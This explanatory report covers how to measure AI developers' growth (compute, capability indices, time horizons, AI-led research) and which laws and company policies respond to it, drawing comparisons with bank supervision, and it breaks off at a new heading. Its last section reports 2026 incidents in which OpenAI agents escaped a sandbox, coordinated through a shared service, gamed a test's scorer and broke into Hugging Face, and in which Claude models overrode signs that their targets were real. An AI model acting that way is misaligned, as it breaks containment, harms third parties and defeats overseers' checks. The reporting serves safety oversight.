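Researchers can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

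Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

A 2025 model still holds the record, probably more because data are missing than because growth has stopped. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models, which developers do not release for download, are limited after early 2025. The fivefold rate is therefore a long-run trend and can't show how fast a particular company's training runs grew in 2026.

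Training compute can also fall while a developer is advancing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better methods for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of initial training and $2 million of the new post-training reaches the performance that used to take $200 million. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

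The count of a model's training compute normally covers only the final training run, but Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or to running models for customers. It is also unclear what the count should include. If a small model is trained on text generated by a larger one, the small model's total could reasonably include some of the compute used to train the larger one.

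Even when the figures are right, the biggest training runs may not belong to the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fiftyfold. But most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Total compute

A broader measure counts all the computing power a developer can use for training, experiments and serving customers. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. Epoch AI converted this into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by making assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

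| End of year | Power capacity (gigawatts) | Equivalent number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 |

Power capacity tripled each year, and computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a broadly similar result for 2025. Total compute is harder to misread than the size of one training run, but it doesn't show what the developer used the chips for.

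### Effective compute

Effective compute tries to account for improvements like those behind GPT-5:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Nobody can observe efficiency directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from the equation

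*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

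The result is very sensitive to *k*, because if extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues had only three usable families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, which gave central estimates of 4×, 5× and 20× a year. With statistical error included, the range was 1× to 50×.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a given test score had fallen since 2023. Two ways of averaging the results gave yearly reductions of 16× and about 60×. Taking other research into account as well, the paper forecast a reduction of about 20× over the following year.

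Published estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year, according to an Epoch AI newsletter that gives a best guess of 10×. The last column of the table below shows what each central estimate and range would imply if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Implied growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 30× (5× to 250×) |
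| Epoch AI newsletter | 10× | 2× to 50× | 50× (10× to 250×) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 100× (10× to 1,000×) |

The last two ranges are the writers' own 80% intervals. MIRI's figure also reflects how few resources developers need to match a capability that already exists. They can do this partly by training on a stronger model's output, which doesn't help the leading developer, so the 100× probably overstates growth at the frontier.

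There may be no single multiplier for efficiency gains. The newsletter describes an experiment that compared a modern design, the transformer, with an older one. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains grow with scale like this, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get bigger.

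This uncertainty matters for any rule that uses effective compute. If a step trigger required new tests after every fourfold increase, a developer would have to test every seven months at growth of 10× a year, but every three months at 250× a year.

### Capability as an index

Testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark works only for a limited time, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones get nearly full marks. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale by assuming that

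predicted score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WinoGrande, an easy reading test, fixes the scale at *D* = 0 and α = 1. On this test, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65). The two models would look similar on WinoGrande alone, but harder benchmarks separate them clearly.

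The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with different units. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports a rise of 6 points a year for models without this ability.

Percentage growth is meaningless on a scale like the ECI's, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A rise from 140 to 154 is therefore not 10% growth, just as a rise from 10°C to 11°C is not a 10% increase in heat. Bank supervisors can compare loan growth of 26% with loan growth of 12%, but an ECI trend can only be compared with earlier ECI trends.

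That comparison can reveal an acceleration, but not reliably. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But their method also produced false positives in an average of 38% of simulations without an acceleration. In real data up to late 2025, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024.

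A single index of capability also doesn't show which skills a model is better or worse at. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and several did worse than expected on a benchmark that used images. A developer could make rapid progress in one dangerous skill without its index rising much.

### Time horizons and doubling times

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take a series of actions) six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is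 the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent can work alone.

Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that it doubles. If it doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*T*) in a year. The table shows this factor for three estimates of *T* for frontier models.

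| Doubling time | Estimate | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3× | 11× |
| 4 months | Possible faster trend from 2024, as first estimated | 8× | 64× |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 17× | about 290× |

The last two doubling times differ by about a month, but the shorter one gives 17-fold growth in a year and the longer one 8-fold. METR (2026) published the shorter figure, 89 days, in January, and in March it corrected an error that had affected its measurements. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the 17-fold figure rather than the 8-fold one.

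The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. By their conversion, this is equivalent to time horizons growing 7.6-fold each year. Progress in the same models therefore looks steady on a chart of capability but accelerating on a chart of time horizons.

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the best models accurately. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set take a person eight hours or more. On 8 May 2026, the same day it added its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A one-hour horizon reaches that limit after only four doublings, which take 16 months at the four-month doubling pace and about a year at the 89-day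 pace.

Shorter horizons are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human task times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. The correction would also affect the growth rate, because METR expects the error to be larger for the most capable models. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

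### How much research the AI does

Anthropic has proposed measuring how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI. Its index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people.

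*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic therefore chose the records and used its own product to rate that product's contribution, a conflict of interest similar to that of a bank grading its own loans.

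Even if the ratings were perfect, a jump from under 1% to 26% wouldn't mean that research had become 26 times more automated. Much of the work is already at AL3, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks to AL4 at once. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can't quadruple again.

The index also does not measure research speed. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and AI does that part instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The job would then take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, but the slowest step still limits the speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step at Anthropic. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that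 AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

Evidence on automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Independent checks may improve. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its employees'.

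### Agents at work

Agents can send messages, change code or operate other software, so the damage their mistakes could do depends partly on how many agents there are and which tools they can use. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

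The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That is about 4.5% of all such changes. Anyone outside the company can observe this activity, but it includes only public work on one site.

These are single readings, so they don't give a growth rate. A count of agents is also a crude measure, because ten agents that can move a company's money may be more dangerous than 10,000 that can only read one folder. A better measure would record how many hours agents ran with each kind of access, such as permission to spend money, install software or contact outside systems. If a developer's total agent-hours rose by 50% but the hours run with access to outside systems rose fivefold, the second increase would deserve more attention. No developer appears to publish these figures.

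### Which measure resembles a bank's assets, and which its loans?

An AI developer's total compute is the closest match to a bank's total assets. Both cover everything the organisation has to work with, regardless of use or risk. The match is loose because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while a bank owns its assets.

Training compute is like a loan in that a developer commits it before anyone knows how the result will turn out. But a loan also exposes the bank to the borrower for years, whereas a trained model that nobody runs creates little lasting exposure, although someone could steal it.

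Deployed agents with access to tools are a better match for loans. Each one gives a system some power to act, and the harm from a bad decision may come later. As with loans, the total can grow quickly while early results look good. Capability then works somewhat like the size of each loan, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access. This gives a rough way to think about exposure:

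exposure = agent-hours × access × capability.

Nobody can calculate this product yet, because access has no agreed unit and capability has no true zero. But it still shows why measuring only one factor can mislead. A developer could double its exposure by giving its existing agents more access, without training a new model or buying more chips.

An AI developer is exposed to risk before it launches a product, so a count limited to customers' agents would leave out incidents that start inside the developer. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

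A developer's own figures also omit some of its exposure. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers on Microsoft computers, and OpenAI's reported capacity probably excludes those computers. Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's compute by about 25%, or 50% at most. The loans that British banks guaranteed under the corset similarly went unmeasured. A developer that lets people download a model has even less idea how many copies are running.

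A bank's staff and controls also need to keep up with its lending. The closest published equivalent for AI is the share of research compute that goes to safety work, which was about 6% at Anthropic in one week of July 2026. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't show its full safety effort. A fall in the share over several years would be more informative than its level in one week.

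### One developer against the field

Supervisors compare banks with their peers. Doing the same for AI developers requires figures for individual companies, but most published figures describe the frontier as a whole.

| Measure | Growth across the field | Evidence on a single developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 5× a year since 2020 | Few estimates for closed models since early 2025 |
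| Total compute | About 3× in 2025 | OpenAI about 4× a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Effective compute | Perhaps 10× to 250× a year | No public estimates |
| ECI | 14 points a year | Scores for individual models, with the leaders close together |
| Time horizon | About 8× to 17× a year since 2024 | Results for some models, unreliable above 16 hours |
| Research led by AI | No figure | Anthropic, from under 1% to 26% in six months |
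| Deployed agents | No figure | Anthropic, for one month |

Total compute gives the clearest comparison. OpenAI's stock of compute grew about a third faster than the world's in 2025, so its share rose. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's compute is probably growing faster still, but the evidence is weaker. One figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main competitor. Outsiders can't separate the compute used by the frontier AI teams at Google and Meta from what the rest of each company uses.

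Banking thresholds would be useless for AI developers, because any fixed limit low enough to seem cautious for a bank would flag the whole industry all the time. The FDIC, for example, runs a separate check when a bank's assets grow by more than 15% in a quarter. Quadrupling in a year means growing by about 41% a quarter, and even the world's total stock of AI compute grew by about 32% a quarter in 2025.

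Individual companies' models have capability scores, but the leaders' scores are too close to distinguish the companies well. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, which is roughly four months of progress. Stanford HAI (2026), in its yearly survey of AI, found that four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 25-point lead wins about 54% of the time.

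When models are this close, their ranking can depend on which developer released a model most recently. METR advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It also measures only some models, and its page lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those without a result. A developer could therefore take the lead without appearing in METR's data.

Developers could see their own acceleration much sooner than outsiders could. They know how much compute each training run used, can test models months before release and can count their agents every day. Measuring effective compute in particular requires this inside knowledge, because published efficiency estimates often assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data, which the Epoch AI newsletter calls clearly false. Comparing developers would require several of them to report the same measures,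 calculated the same way, to someone who could check them.

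## Which AI safety rules already respond to growth?

An AI developer's growth is hard to measure, but governments and companies have based rules on several of the available measures. The laws mostly use level triggers, based on training compute or revenue. Some companies used step triggers to schedule safety tests but have since abandoned those triggers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also defined rate triggers, which depend on how fast AI is improving.

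### Laws that apply above a fixed size

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in this group, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

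This trigger can apply before a model is finished. Under the Act, developers are expected to know before a large training run ends that it will pass the threshold, because they plan such runs well ahead, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, even if its training compute was below the threshold.

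EU lawmakers intended 10²⁵ FLOP as an "initial threshold" that would change as algorithms and hardware improve, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a rate that takes them from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months. The largest run Epoch AI knows of used about 50 times the EU threshold.

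California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model). A developer could therefore pass the threshold by modifying an existing model.

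Most of the California duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report with each new model, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Legislators had weakened the bill to meet objections, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, a California Assembly committee analysis shows. They also removed the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology advises the Legislature on how to update the law's scope.

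New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Lawmakers replaced this test with California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). They also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, will administer the law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*).

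None of these triggers depends on how fast a company grows. The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028.

### Tests after each multiple of effective compute

Three companies planned to test their models for dangerous abilities after effective compute had grown by a set multiple, and each company measured its own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests after a twofold increase. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped the fixed multiple when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

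Anthropic's experience shows why such a rule is hard to apply. Its original policy, from September 2023, combined the fourfold step with a three-month limit, because later refinements can make a model more capable without much extra compute. To leave a safety margin, the tests also had to show that a dangerous ability was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away. If a developer passed that test and then increased effective compute fourfold, a 1.5-fold margin (6/4) would remain when the next test fell due.

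In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold step but extended the time limit to six months. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it found that the shorter limit led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it could not confidently predict what a larger model could do.

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold step too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic gives no specific reason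 in the policy's changelog for dropping the fourfold step. But the policy avoids detailed tests in general, on the grounds that nobody can yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous.

Under the new schedule, Anthropic no longer has to estimate effective compute, but a fixed interval allows more growth between reports when progress is fast. In six months, effective compute would grow fourfold at a rate of 16-fold a year, and tenfold at a rate of 100-fold a year. The requirement to analyse a significantly more capable model could cover growth between reports, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

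### When AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic's current policy also contains a rate trigger. It belongs to a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Extended means over at least three generations of models.
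2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, the test requires growth by a factor of *g*². In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold, and doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough by itself, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

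The July 2026 revision narrowed the test to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose effective compute had been growing 9-fold a year, but other sources of progress would now deliver only 3-fold growth. If AI does enough of the research to bring the total back to 9-fold, it has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been (3² is 9), but the observed pace hasn't changed. The revised policy doesn't count this because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

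Anthropic does the measuring itself. Its staff draft the assessment, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. Outside reviewers have begun to check the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. But after seeing extensive non-public data, METR thought the models might plausibly have already crossed their early warning threshold.

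Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to its stock market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a safety report published with the model), dated the day before the filing, concludes that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two findings are compatible, because the system card's finding concerns a single model and the filing's concerns the direction of the company's research.

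The trigger can fire before the acceleration shows up in a finished model, because the policy allows for expected as well as observed progress. The ladder for banks can't, because it responds only after reported capital falls. But a forecast leaves more room for judgment, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice past accelerations right away, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

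Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop Anthropic's work. The measures it plans for this stage include research into much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller one. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations:

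- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then match their safety measures, and delay as needed until it does.

Neither commitment applies if some competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, although Anthropic can still choose to pause. Prompt corrective action has no such exception, so an undercapitalized bank must stop growing even if its rivals are in worse shape.

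Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The original version committed it to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

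OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement that could be reached in either of two ways. The first, which it called a leading indicator, was an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The second, a lagging indicator, was based on the rate of progress. AI had to produce a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI itself would judge whether the level had been reached, on the advice of an internal safety group. If it had, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

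If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example baseline, five years of progress in one would multiply it by about 59,000 (9⁵), compared with 81 (9²) for a doubled pace. The requirement for several months of evidence guards against false alarms, but three months at five times the 2024 pace would already equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

### A developer whose compute grows fourfold in a year

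Suppose a developer's largest model at the start of 2027 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each new model uses more, reaching 2 × 10²⁶ by the end of the year. Better algorithms also make training four times as efficient, so effective compute grows 16-fold. The developer's revenue passes $500 million for the first time during the year. Growth is steady, and the normal pace is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example. The table applies all the rules above to this developer, including the ones that companies have dropped.

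| Trigger | When it fires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | Before 2027 | Evaluation, attack testing and incident reports |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ operations | Around the end of June | Duties that apply to all frontier developers |
| California and New York: $500 million revenue | January 2028 | Further duties, including a published safety plan |
| OpenAI's former twofold step | End of March, June, September and December | New tests |
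| Anthropic's former fourfold step | End of June and December | New tests |
| Google DeepMind's former sixfold step | Late August | New tests |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | Does not fire | |
| OpenAI's fivefold pace | Does not fire | |

The developer's progress is about 26% faster than normal (ln 16 / ln 9 is 1.26), well short of double. Doubling would require 81-fold growth in the year, so with compute growing fourfold, its algorithms would have to become about 20 times as efficient. Anthropic would then also have to find it plausible that AI's contribution to research explained much of the increase.

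Without any efficiency gain, the twofold step would trigger only twice and the fourfold step only once, and the sixfold step would not trigger until the following April.

A smaller developer whose compute rose from 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have grown just as fast without reaching any of the legal compute thresholds. With the same efficiency gains, it would have triggered the company steps on the same dates. Level triggers leave out small, fast-growing developers, which makes sense if only the largest models can do serious harm, but less sense if safety work is most likely to fall behind while a developer is growing quickly.

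### Supervising AI developers like banks

Peter Wills, a researcher who publishes with GovAI, wants governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. His essay *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes that officials should be able to read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They could start with informal advice and, if they found serious risks, delay a product, require changes to it or revoke a licence. The longer article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that this gives officials a lot of discretion and argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work.

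Wills would use a level trigger to decide which developers to supervise. For example, the law could ban training above a set amount of compute unless the developer accepts supervision. His essay proposes no growth trigger, but supervisors could still treat fast growth as a reason to ask questions, as FDIC case managers do.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, published on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills's work. It argues that the most serious risks are likely to arise while developers use their best models internally, so tests timed around product releases could miss them. Supervisors would therefore need a constant flow of information and a separate team for each company. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. A similar arrangement for AI looks affordable because, by the essay's count, only three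 to six US companies are at the frontier. But supervisors would still rely on the companies to select and summarise much of what they see.

Mehta does use growth as a trigger. His proposal, borrowed from the Basel standards for banks, starts with a risk score for each model:

ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". Autonomy reflects how freely the model can act, and reach reflects how many users and other systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Officials would add up the scores for the most important developers and track how quickly the total rises over weeks to a few quarters. They would also look at results from tests for dangerous abilities and how fast scores on agent tasks are improving. Mehta calls the result the Capability Surge Index.

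The index would work like the credit-to-GDP gap for banks. When it rises, officials would have to explain publicly whether they are tightening the rules, but they would still make the decision. Tighter rules could mean more testing, independent audits, less access to tools or slower deployment, and officials would relax them when progress slowed. Mehta does not set a growth rate at which officials should tighten the rules, and the proposal is untested. He suggests starting with a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies he has in mind have no power to require the reports.

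The scoring method could also miss part of a boom. Suppose the leading model's effective compute, autonomy and reach all double in one year. On fixed scales, its score would rise eightfold. But it was already the industry's highest on autonomy and reach, so it scores 1 on both before and after, and its ECAR only doubles. The agent tests in the index might pick up some of the difference. Fixed scales would avoid the problem, but they would require an agreed unit of autonomy.

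Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and no market that keeps repricing a developer's risk, and no central bank could step in if the safeguards failed. The index also covers the whole industry, so a developer growing much faster than its rivals could go unnoticed if the others slowed. Mehta proposes no equivalent of the FDIC's Growth Monitoring System to identify such a developer.

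## Would fast growth give early warning of trouble at an AI developer?

A system like the FDIC's for monitoring banks would be useful for AI developers only if unusually fast growth tends to come before trouble. The clearest trouble so far came in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The incidents fit fairly well with one explanation from banking, that checks fall behind growth, but there are too few of them to show that growth predicts trouble.

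### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well the models could exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, but the agents got out and searched for anything that might help them pass. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

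| Date | What happened | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents through a shared internal service | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents have by now gained unapproved internet access, and an internal team notices some of it around this time | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 |
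| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the shared service, and OpenAI shuts it down | 6 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new protections | 4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and links it to the break-in | |

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the program that scored it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their findings therefore can't explain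 why the warning signs in May and June led to so little.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also found fault with the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

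In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Growth or a badly set-up test?

A misconfigured test is enough to explain how Anthropic's models reached the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had no internet connection. A developer that wasn't growing could have made the same mistake. Capability mattered too, because a weaker model with the same connection could not have broken into anything. Growth helps explain the incidents only if the speed of development made the mistake more likely or harder to notice. All four incidents came from one partner's tests, so they are closer to one event than four.

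A measure of growth might not have singled out the OpenAI model responsible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already had, so a trigger based on training compute could have missed it.

OpenAI also had more direct warnings than growth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. A growth signal would at most have prompted someone to look more closely at the agents, and responders were already looking at them on 27 June.

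### Controls that fell behind

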